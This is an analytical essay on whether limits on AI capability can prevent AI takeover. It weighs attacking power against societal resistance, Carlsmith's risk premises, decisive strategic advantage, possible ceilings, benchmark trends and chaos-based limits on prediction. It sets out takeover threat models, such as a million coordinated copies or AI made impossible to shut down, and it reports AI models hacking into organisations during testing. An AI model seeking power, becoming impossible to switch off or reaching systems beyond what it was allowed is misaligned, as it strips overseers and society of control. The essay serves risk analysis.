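# Whether capability limits can prevent AI takeover, and how societal resilience scales with many capable adversaries

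## What a capability limit would have to do to prevent takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, either suddenly or in stages. Most writing about it concerns whether AI systems would have goals that conflict with human ones, and whether developers could find and correct the conflict in time. The essay *Set Sail For Fail?* complains that people have written far less about how such systems would win. One reason to think they would not win is that their capabilities will stay too limited, whatever their goals. Whether that is right depends on how capable AI systems become, singly and together, and on societal resilience, which is a society's ability to resist attacks, keep essential functions running during them and recover afterwards.

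An AI takeover could be violent or happen without any attack. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Holden Karnofsky on AI "defeating" humanity, by which he meant everyone being killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a route without an attack, in which firms and armies hand over one decision after another to keep up with automated rivals, until people cannot switch the machines off without losing their livelihoods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both passively ceding control and having it actively undermined as loss of control. Both can be takeover in the sense used here, and ceding control becomes takeover once people want it back and cannot get it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) stresses that humans could also lose control of their own institutions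 without any AI gaining it, which would be bad but would not be a takeover.

### The argument in premises

Stated in full, the argument from limits runs as follows:

1. AI capability will stop rising at some level.
2. That level lies below what takeover requires.
3. It will stay below.
4. Therefore AI systems will not take over.

A capability ceiling is a level of ability that AI systems cannot pass, either at all or with given resources, methods or data. The takeover threshold is the combined attacking ability needed to overcome a society's resistance at a given time.

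Few dispute that AI capability has some ceiling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI systems that improve their successors, points out that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. He lists several kinds of ceiling, from the limits of intelligence itself down to those of silicon chips and training data, and thinks progress might stall well short of the highest. But he also allows that progress might level off only many orders of magnitude above its starting point. A ceiling would therefore prevent takeover only if it lay below the threshold for takeover.

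A third term, headroom, is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has no headroom because a careful adult already plays perfectly, while long multiplication has a lot. Headroom is a property of the task, whereas a ceiling is a property of the machine, so even an AI with a very high ceiling would gain nothing at a task without headroom.

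Suppose development stops at an AI no better than a good human professional, such as a competent engineer who can also write a contract and run a project. One copy of this system in a company's data centre amounts to one more employee. The world already contains many able professionals with bad intentions, and none of them has taken it over. If someone runs a million copies, the capability limit is unchanged, but the danger now depends on what a million professionals could do together against everyone else. A claim that the limit is low enough to prevent takeover must therefore take into account what all the copies could do together.

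### Attacking power and resistance

It helps to write the comparison as an inequality. Let a stand for the ability of each AI system, n for the number of systems and k for how well they coordinate. On the other side, let d stand for the defenders, t for their tools and e for how far they depend on AI. Takeover is feasible when

P(a, n, k) > R(d, t, e)

where P is attacking power and R is resistance. This is bookkeeping and no more than that, since nobody has units for either side. Still, the directions are fairly clear. Attacking power rises with ability, number and coordination. Resistance rises with more defenders and better tools, and it falls as the defenders come to depend on the systems they might have to fight.

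T is the lowest ability per copy at which the inequality holds, given the values of the other variables. The argument from limits succeeds only if the ceiling on ability stays below T at every future date. T falls when more copies run, when they coordinate better, or when society relies on them more. It rises when defences improve. So a ceiling that was low enough in one decade can be too high in the next, even if no machine has become more able.

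The attackers' ability, number and coordination are separate quantities, but arguments about AI often run them together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for instance, forecasts both AIs that can outsmart humans and a total of AI cognitive capability that dwarfs humanity's. The million professionals might meet or approach the second description without ever meeting the first. Greater numbers also help with some tasks and not others. A thousand good sprinters can search a forest much faster than one can, but they can't run a hundred metres any faster. Coordination matters as much, because a million copies that share one plan resemble the staff of a large state, while a million that each pursue a private scheme are closer to a crime wave.

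The resistance an AI would face can also change. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the feasibility of undermining human control depends on the resources an AI can reach, such as critical infrastructure, and on the safeguards around it. Better safeguards raise the minimum capability needed to undermine them, and some AI progress may help with oversight. *Set Sail For Fail?* gives the example of an advanced AI in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle, which could do nothing of interest. It would also be severely constrained in seventeenth-century London. The risk comes from putting it in a connected society, where strangers can rent computing power and people deal with one another through screens.

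Dependence on AI is hard to treat separately because it links attacking power to society's resistance. A government that distrusts the million professional-level copies can disconnect them with little harm beyond long queues if they only answer customer complaints, but disconnecting them would itself be a disaster if they schedule freight, balance the electricity grid and staff hospitals' back offices. The commercial success that puts a million copies to work therefore raises attacking power and lowers resistance at the same time. It may also strengthen the defenders, since they can employ copies of their own.

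*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes the judgement that AI capabilities are still insufficient to allow a loss of control, although evidence of control-undermining abilities is growing. In the notation above, the inequality does not hold today. This does not support the premise that the level "will stay below", because that premise covers all later dates, when every term may have changed.

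### Four claims that pass for one

People who say that AI will be "too limited" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

They may mean that AI cannot exceed humans, which caps a, the ability of each system. The claim is already false if it covers every ability, since calculators and chess programs outperform humans, so anyone defending the claim has to restrict it to the abilities that bring power. Even then, the limit does less to prevent takeover than people expect, because the professional-level AI meets it by stipulation and there are still a million copies of that AI.

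A second position is that AI can exceed humans but gains little power by it. *The Three AI Pills* (thezvi, 2026) describes a group of people who expect considerably more advanced AI but think the practical value of more intelligence will cap out. In the inequality, this means that P flattens as a grows. Evidence for this has to come largely from how much wars, markets or elections depend on better thinking, and how much on materials, time and other people's cooperation. *Set Sail For Fail?* challenges this position by excluding advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman persuasion, leaving the AI only speed, memory and better planning, and still arriving at dangerous scenarios. The essay compares this with armies, which can be stronger overall without being better in every respect. However, the scenarios also assume a hostile goal and a complete failure of safety work,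 so they bear on what is possible but hardly on how likely it is.

Others concede that AI could gain power but argue that defenders will keep pace. Strictly speaking, this is not a capability limit, because attackers could keep growing more powerful as long as resistance grew with them. Defenders would have to keep pace indefinitely, which a capability ceiling would make unnecessary. Timing also matters a good deal. Ten million defending copies may well oppose the million attacking ones, but they could be deployed a year too late. Ord observes that self-improving AI could widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival only a few months behind, and could speed up the creation of risks relative to society's response.

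Finally, some expect people to restrict AI by choice. Ord lists several possible restrictions, including speed limits on monthly capability gains, enforced pauses at set levels and bans on certain methods of self-improvement. A government could also license a thousand copies of the professional-level system and forbid the other 999,000. Such restrictions are policies, which people can adopt or abandon, whereas the other three claims are predictions. Predicting that governments will adopt such policies requires political evidence, which is mixed. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, cites human cloning as a technology that people have largely chosen not to pursue, and climate change as a danger they recognised decades ago and have not stopped.

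Confusing the policy of limiting AI capabilities with predictions that they will level off naturally can leave them with no limit. Anyone who expects a natural limit has little reason to impose one, and that expectation may be wrong.

### Where a limit enters Carlsmith's argument

In his report, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith divides the case for AI catastrophe into six premises and assigns each a probability, conditional on those before it. The report concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power, such as hacking, research or military strategy. They also plan in pursuit of objectives and are strategically aware, meaning that their models of the world represent the effects of gaining power over humans.

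| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | What a capability limit would do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Deny it, if the limit lies below the APS level |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Nothing directly |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | Little, though deliberate restriction of a system's abilities could help |
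| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Make it less likely |
| This scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | Deny it, if the limit lies between large damage and takeover |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of humanity's future | 95% | Nothing |

Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in May 2022. He asks readers not to put too much weight on the numbers, but they help show how much a capability limit could reduce the risk. Lowering the first premise, on APS systems, to 10% would reduce the total to about 0.8% if the other premises stayed the same. Carlsmith thinks it would be "weirdly confident" to go below 10% on that premise. Raising it to 100% would bring the total to about 8%. Lowering only the scaling premise, from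 40% to 10%, would give about 1.3%.

The professional-level AI shows how the two denials differ. A single copy does not outperform the best humans at anything, so it is not an APS system. But Carlsmith allows an APS system to consist of many smaller interacting systems. If a million copies together did better research than the best human researchers, they could qualify, in which case a limit on each copy's capability would not make the first premise false.

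The argument therefore depends mainly on scaling, and Carlsmith is rather cautious about whether AI would succeed. He notes that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from the end of human control. An AI that outperforms the best individual workers would not necessarily outperform the best human collectives using the best technology, including AI that works as intended. Success depends on the opposition as well as the attacker's absolute capability, and defences by then will differ from those of 2021. He also doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger, as one would expect if T keeps moving.

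### World domination and the upper bound

The best-known description of what an AI would need for takeover is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined in 2014 as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what suffices depends on circumstances, so a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi 2023, a translation of a 2018 Japanese paper) defines the advantage more strictly, as "having effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents".

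This is a very high bar, but a takeover could happen even if AI never clears it. Carlsmith stresses that many competing AI systems could leave humans without power even if none of them ruled the rest. Humans have similarly left chimpanzees without power, although no single human institution rules the world.

Takahashi's own scheme allows for such cases. In his singleton scenario, one self-improving system gains the decisive advantage. In the multipolar scenario, treaties or other outside factors keep systems from gaining it, though one still might. In the ecosystem scenario, performance levels off before any system can gain it, but many autonomous systems become so entangled with each other and with human activity that nobody can shut them down, as is now true of the power grid. Only the upper-bound scenario has a fundamental limit that keeps AI from getting that far.

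Six constraints decide between these futures. Two concern whether the system can cope with varied situations without instructions and whether it can improve its own structure. Two others are physical limits on energy and time. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, while a switching operation in the computers Takahashi considered takes roughly 10⁻¹⁷. He concludes that it is physically possible for an ordinary device to compute as much as a brain does, but that going far beyond would take a great deal of energy. Developing new hardware also requires physical experiments, which take time.

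The remaining two constraints concern competition. Many prediction problems get harder so quickly as variables are added that extra computing power brings only slight gains. A small lead over rivals is therefore not enough for one agent to dominate, although a lucky one might last long enough to become permanent. Adding copies also does not extend an agent's advantage indefinitely, because signals cannot travel faster than light and distant copies need time to agree. Both constraints make domination by one agent harder, but they do much less to stop a million professional-level copies from becoming indispensable.

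Takahashi's two descriptions of the upper-bound scenario do not quite match. His abstract places the limit at sub-human cognitive ability, while the body of the paper says that AI will not learn to operate autonomously, without human instructions. These limits differ because a system can be highly capable without being autonomous, and vice versa. Autonomy seems to define the scenario, because he allows for ecosystems made up of AI below human level and separates the ecosystem and upper-bound scenarios by whether machines can perceive, judge and act by themselves.

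If that reading is correct, the ecosystem scenario could still happen under a capability ceiling at, or even somewhat below, the level of a good professional. The million copies would have no decisive strategic advantage, and for years they might do exactly what their owners asked. But people could no longer switch them off without serious losses, so R would have fallen.

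## Where limits on AI capability could come from, and how close they are

Capability limits can prevent takeover only if at least one of them keeps AI below T, the lowest ability per copy at which takeover becomes feasible. Ord lists six kinds of limit, which apply at very different levels of ability. His paper is about AI systems that design their own successors, but the same limits would constrain systems that people improve.

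### Six possible ceilings

The highest limit on AI capability is the limit of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, could lose a game if its opponent started with an overwhelming advantage, and could not predict some chaotic systems. But people face the same limits, and they are not optimal reasoners. To take over, AI systems would have to outdo human defenders, which they could do while still far from optimal.

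Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, suggests that intelligence might run into a lower limit that emerges from its own complexity. His example is Dunbar's number. Across primate species, average group size rises with brain size, and the correlation implies that a human can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are close to the limit on intelligence, and little reason to think that it lies far above them. His argument leaves open how high the limit is, so it can't support the premise that the limit lies below T. Dunbar's number also hasn't prevented people from building armies and companies of a million, which they did by using writing, rank and law. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He was arguing against runaway exponential growth in intelligence, which takeover does not require.

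He also points to computational complexity. Some problems grow harder so fast that exponentially better computers make little difference, and no computer can solve undecidable problems. Programs avoid much of this difficulty with heuristics, shortcuts that usually give good answers, but these have limits too. Human defenders would again face the same problems as the AI.

The next limit is the most intelligence that a given quantity of matter and energy can support. Ord considers this limit on a cosmic scale, where the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars and growth beyond it would be slow. The limit still leaves plenty of room for growth on Earth. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt power station could supply 50 million machines as efficient as a brain. Nobody knows how to build such machines, but the brain shows that physics permits that efficiency.

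Silicon chips may never come close to the physical limits on computation, but their limitations alone are unlikely to rule out AI at the level of a good professional. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites estimates that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. A single high-end AI chip of the mid-2020s performs about 10¹⁵ at low precision. The brain estimates are rough, and equal arithmetic does not guarantee equal ability.

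Chips, electricity and money are more likely to limit how many copies can run. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, median daily spending on coding agents among OpenAI's researchers reached $2,400 in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000, roughly the cost of another well-paid engineer. But the cost of a given task is falling. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, beats its predecessor on a test of multi-step professional work at less than a third of the cost.

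Algorithms could impose a lower ceiling if even the best possible neural network falls well short of what other designs could do with the same computing power. Sceptics have long doubted that current methods would scale up to general intelligence. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected such claims and replied that leading systems did not yet seem to be hitting limits so long as developers had the computing power to enlarge them. Walsh observed that learning algorithms often reach a level on a task beyond which no tuning helps. A limit like this could well lie below T, but it would last only until someone found a better algorithm, and AI companies now use AI in that search. It therefore supports the premise that the ceiling lies below T more than the premise that it will stay there.

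Training data may impose another limit. Much of what people know never gets written down, because they can't put it into words or because it depends on the situation. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is about to deteriorate without being able to say how. An AI that learned mainly from text could be highly capable in general and still lack such skills. That would keep it below T only if takeover requires them.

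Finally, progress may stall early, either because of a weakness in the AI systems that start the process or because their successors become too large and complicated to improve. In Walsh's simple example of diminishing returns, the first redesign adds half of the original ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, so even an endless series of redesigns would never more than double the original ability. A stall could happen at any level of ability, including just above today's systems, which makes it the most promising of the six for anyone who hopes that limits will prevent takeover. However, a stall is hard to predict from theory, and people who expect one have to argue from trends.

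### How little early growth reveals about a plateau

Trends are a poor guide to where growth will stop. Ord illustrates a plateau with the logistic equation, in which A is ability, k sets the initial growth rate and K is the height of the plateau:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The first term on its own gives exponential growth. The second acts as a brake, and while A is much smaller than K it hardly matters. As A approaches K the two terms come to cancel, and growth stops. If A starts at A₀, its value at time t is

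A(t) = K / (1 + ((K − A₀)/A₀)e^(−kt))

Two hypothetical AI systems both start with an ability score of 1, which would double every year if nothing slowed it. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000.

| Years | No ceiling | K = 100 | K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.88 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.48 | 7.99 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 63.6 |
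| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 929 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 99.7 | 7,662 |

After three years the two systems differ by about 6%, although one ceiling is a hundred times as high as the other. In practice an observer would not know the growth rate either, and could explain a measurement of 7.48 at that point equally well by the lower ceiling or by no ceiling and a doubling time of 12.4 months instead of 12. If T were 1,000 on this scale, the lower ceiling would permanently prevent takeover, while the system with the higher ceiling would pass T soon after the tenth year.

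The logistic equation is a relatively easy case for predicting a ceiling, because the term that slows growth takes effect smoothly. Ord also allows for slowing terms that start near zero and follow some other formula, in which case early data may show no sign of the ceiling. He similarly concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out that explosive growth is under way.

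### Limits on the speed of self-improvement

A limit on how fast AI improves is different from a limit on how good it can get, though the two are easily confused. Ord's analysis centres on generation time, the time it takes to complete one loop in which AI helps produce better AI. This ranges from seconds for rewriting the software around a model, to months for improving the main training run, to decades for replacing the present method of printing chips. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone can reduce these times to zero, since some steps need a minimum amount of time however clever the researcher is.

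He takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist. If digital researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, they then run twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. These times add up to four years, by which point speed would be infinite. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings are unaffected and make computers 16 times faster after three years and nine months. Speed then grows 16-fold every year, reaching 256 times the original after one more year and 4,096 times after two. The three-month minimum keeps speed from becoming infinite, but growth never stops in this calculation.

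Once generation time reaches its minimum, equal percentage gains per round give exponential growth, as here, while equal absolute gains give linear growth. Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would run into both kinds of limit, with growth speeding up as machines took over the research, settling at a fast exponential once generation time stopped falling, and flattening later near a ceiling. A longer generation time would help defenders by giving them more time before AI reached T, but it would not keep AI below T. Even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would fit a decade of progress at the human rate into each year.

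### A bounded scale and unbounded power

Hutter's paper contains an apparent proof that intelligence has a maximum. It uses a measure he developed with Shane Legg, which averages an agent's expected performance over every environment it might face and gives simpler environments more weight. Scores lie between zero and one, so intelligence cannot explode on this scale. The best possible agent, AIXI, is a mathematical idealisation that no real computer can run, though real agents could get closer and closer to it.

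But Hutter points out that among very capable agents, a tiny difference in score might decide which of them survives or holds power. He compares this to winner-take-all sports decided by a split second, though he admits the analogy is weak. The effect is clearer in a plan with 100 steps that fails if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the plan 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time. Accuracy per step rises by only 0.9 percentage points, out of a possible one, but the chance of success more than doubles.

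This means that a maximum score of one provides protection only if humans are already so near it that further gains would be useless. Small gains do stop mattering in some cases, such as noughts and crosses, where players soon run out of headroom. Hutter doubts that humans are near the maximum but cannot rule it out. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and he knows of no good argument for placing humans near the top of the scale. Even if humans were close to the maximum, AI systems could still be faster and have more information to work with, as the million professional-level copies would.

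### Why a ceiling might fall near human level

Walsh criticises people who treat human intelligence as a tipping point beyond which machine intelligence must increase rapidly. He argues that human intelligence is one region on a spectrum that runs up from cockroaches, and that the history of science should make people wary of thinking themselves special. The same objection applies to the idea that AI cannot exceed human level. It would be a strange coincidence if the limits of physics, silicon or neural networks fell at the level evolution happened to reach.

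One good reason it might not be a coincidence is that AI systems learn from people. Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text that people wrote, so success at that stage means matching the writers. To go further, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This works well for mathematics and code, because a proof or a program can pass a check even when no person could have written it. No such check exists for choosing a research direction or judging whether an argument is sound. Ord notes that performance may plateau where verifiable rewards are missing, even with unlimited computing power. AI might therefore get stuck below T if takeover requires good judgement about people, institutions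 and uncertain plans.

Some recent evidence suggests that AI models struggle with tasks that call for judgement. On 20 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published results on such tasks. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. TechRadar reports that, in OpenAI's internal figures, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing software for running and serving models, and that they still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems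 but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

The weakness of this case is that several abilities that bring power are easy to check. A break-in to a computer system either works or fails, and a trading strategy makes or loses money. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, and OpenAI disclosed that its system had hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face (The Korea Times, *AI industry debate*). OpenAI assessed GPT-6.2 Astra as reaching its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity (quoted in Zvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Human-written text is also a looser limit than it first appears, because a model that matched each specialist only in the specialist's own field would already know more than any person alive.

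These two limits would therefore most likely produce an AI that far exceeds people at some things and lags behind them at others. Its weaknesses could still prevent takeover if the lagging abilities were indispensable and the AI couldn't make up for them with human helpers or sheer numbers.

### What the measurements show

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time skilled people typically need for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The blog post *metr time horizons now 10x year* (2026) calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. METR also publishes a stricter version for 80% success, which Naam traces in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude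 Mythos Preview in early 2026.

METR then ran out of tasks hard enough to measure a model's horizon, which it finds by seeing where the model starts to fail. A model that completes nearly every task leaves too few failures to locate that point. As Ord notes, the longest tasks took people 16 hours, and METR warned against using the suite for anything beyond that. Lee (2026) had suggested in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially.

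The time-horizon scale is uneven even within its range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks between two and thirty minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in horizons thus required less progress than an equal multiple would at longer lengths.

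The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the index. By that rule, the 17-point gain means the time horizon grew about tenfold in thirteen months, with no sign of a plateau.

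Scores on two harder tests rose quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. At its release in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with different supporting software, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context. On FrontierMath Tier 4, which contains Epoch's hardest mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports.

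Test scores have to flatten near 100%, so they can look just like a logistic plateau even while the ability being tested keeps growing. An arithmetic test, for example, gives full marks to both a bright twelve-year-old and a professor of mathematics. Showing that the ability itself has stopped growing would require harder tests of the same ability on which newer systems did no better. The two ARC-AGI-3 results also show that an apparent limit of the model may come from the software around it.

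A rising time horizon can also overstate progress. Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures that engineers use for machines. It could rise to infinity while the AI became perfectly reliable at only a fairly narrow range of office tasks, and still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has units that each represent an equal gain in ability, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. A higher score is evidence that one model is better than another, but Lewis thinks it doesn't show how much better. If he is right, benchmark curves don't support claims that AI is "hitting a wall" any more than they support claims that it is exploding.

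Records of actual work avoid some of these problems. Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI, and finds that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests. Benchmark extrapolations give horizons 41 and 33 times as long. This gap should lower estimates of how capable today's systems are in practice, but it is much weaker evidence of a ceiling. TechRadar reports that, by OpenAI's own estimates, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. These figures suggest that the agents are unreliable but improving quickly.

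### How near the brakes are

The most direct investigation of what might slow AI down took place at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR believed that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would greatly slow progress over the following twelve months.

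That last finding matters most here because it bears on three of Ord's ceilings, but it is also the one METR trusts least. Infobae reports that METR's researchers changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and have no confidence in the conclusion. They also warned that the index they used covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam mentions an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, AI's contribution could be smaller than METR estimates, and progress would depend more on how long companies can keep raising their budgets.

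Forecasters disagree sharply about how soon AI could become extremely capable. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that some evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year, and that systems emerging from an intelligence explosion could easily overpower human civilisation. According to the article, most people who worry about these risks still think the extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

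Forecasts of slower progress rest either on resource limits or on the gap between tests and real work. *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending. For example, a company that spends 1% of its computing budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending fiftyfold without enlarging the budget, but once the share reaches 50%, that spending can at most double. The post does not predict a plateau, however, and it still gives three years as a reasonable median for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities.

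Naam's forecast depends on AI continuing to lag on real work. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take only twenty months if horizons at OpenAI doubled every four months, as they have on METR's tests. He argues that horizons at OpenAI are growing far more slowly, and that the gap widened between June and October. Five months at one company is a short record for predicting a lasting slowdown, as the logistic table suggests. Naam and those who forecast faster progress disagree about whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks, which more data could settle.

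According to The Korea Times, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, produced with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, finds that current systems show early signs of some of the capabilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that could enable it, and that the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk are "unusually ambiguous". Like the similar judgement in the Singapore Consensus, this one covers only present systems. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies devoted more time to safeguards. Limiting the ability of each agent would address only part of this risk, because it also depends on many agents acting together.

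## Limits on prediction and long-range planning

A highly capable AI might still gain little power if it could not foresee the results of its actions. Taking control of a society could require years of planning around elections, markets and the decisions of millions of people, some of which may be impossible for any mind to predict. In that case, an AI's power to attack would level off as its ability rises, and an AI far above the human level would have a much smaller advantage than one would expect from its test scores.

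The best support for this view comes from chaos theory. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so two nearly identical starting states soon lead to quite different outcomes.

### The pinball calculation

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, illustrates the limit with a simplified pinball machine. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat board, and a ball bounces between them without losing speed. The ball's path follows simple geometry, but it is hard to predict because nobody can know exactly where the ball starts.

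Let R be the radius of each disk and L the gap between disks. Let b be the distance between the ball's line of travel and a parallel line through the disk's centre. If the ball strikes at an angle θ from head-on, then b = R sin θ. A small error db in the ball's position therefore produces an error in the angle of

dθ = db / (R cos θ)

which is at least db/R. The bounce turns the ball by 2θ, so the error in its new direction is 2dθ. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, its error in position has grown to at least

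2L dθ ≥ (2L/R) db

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. After 12 bounces, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, becomes 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit a disk in the centre could miss it. Better engineering can't extend the prediction much further, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more exact.

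Short of the atomic limit, better measurement does help, but slowly. The number of bounces before an initial error ε grows to 2 cm is

N = log(2 cm / ε) / log 5

| Initial error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

If each bounce multiplies the error by five, a thousandfold gain in precision lets us predict about 4.3 more bounces (log 1000 / log 5), however good the original measurement was. Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that any system with exponentially growing errors gives logarithmic returns of this kind. Their main example is the weather, where simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. According to the American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021),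 five-day weather forecasts are now as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980, so forty years of better instruments and vastly faster computers extended forecasts of that accuracy by four days.

Still, predicting four more bounces than an opponent could be a decisive advantage. Someone who measures the ball to within a micrometre can predict six bounces. An AI that measures it to within a nanometre can predict ten, and would win almost any bet about the last four. As with the other limits on intelligence, an AI attempting a takeover would only have to do better than its human opponents.

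Many plans also work without forecasting any particular event. A fraudster who sends a million emails doesn't know who will reply, but can count on some fraction of the recipients replying. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not. They add that in some systems the statistics also shift unpredictably, which would make this kind of plan fail too.

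### Steering instead of predicting

Professional pinball players can play far better than novices without being able to predict a thirteenth bounce. AI Impacts describes how they catch the ball on the flippers, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them, and keep it away from the parts of the board where it moves chaotically. The same page concludes that the disks put a ceiling on a player's ability, because nobody can plan a consistently good strategy without predicting what will happen. But the calculation only shows a limit on how far ahead a spectator can predict, which doesn't determine how well a player can do.

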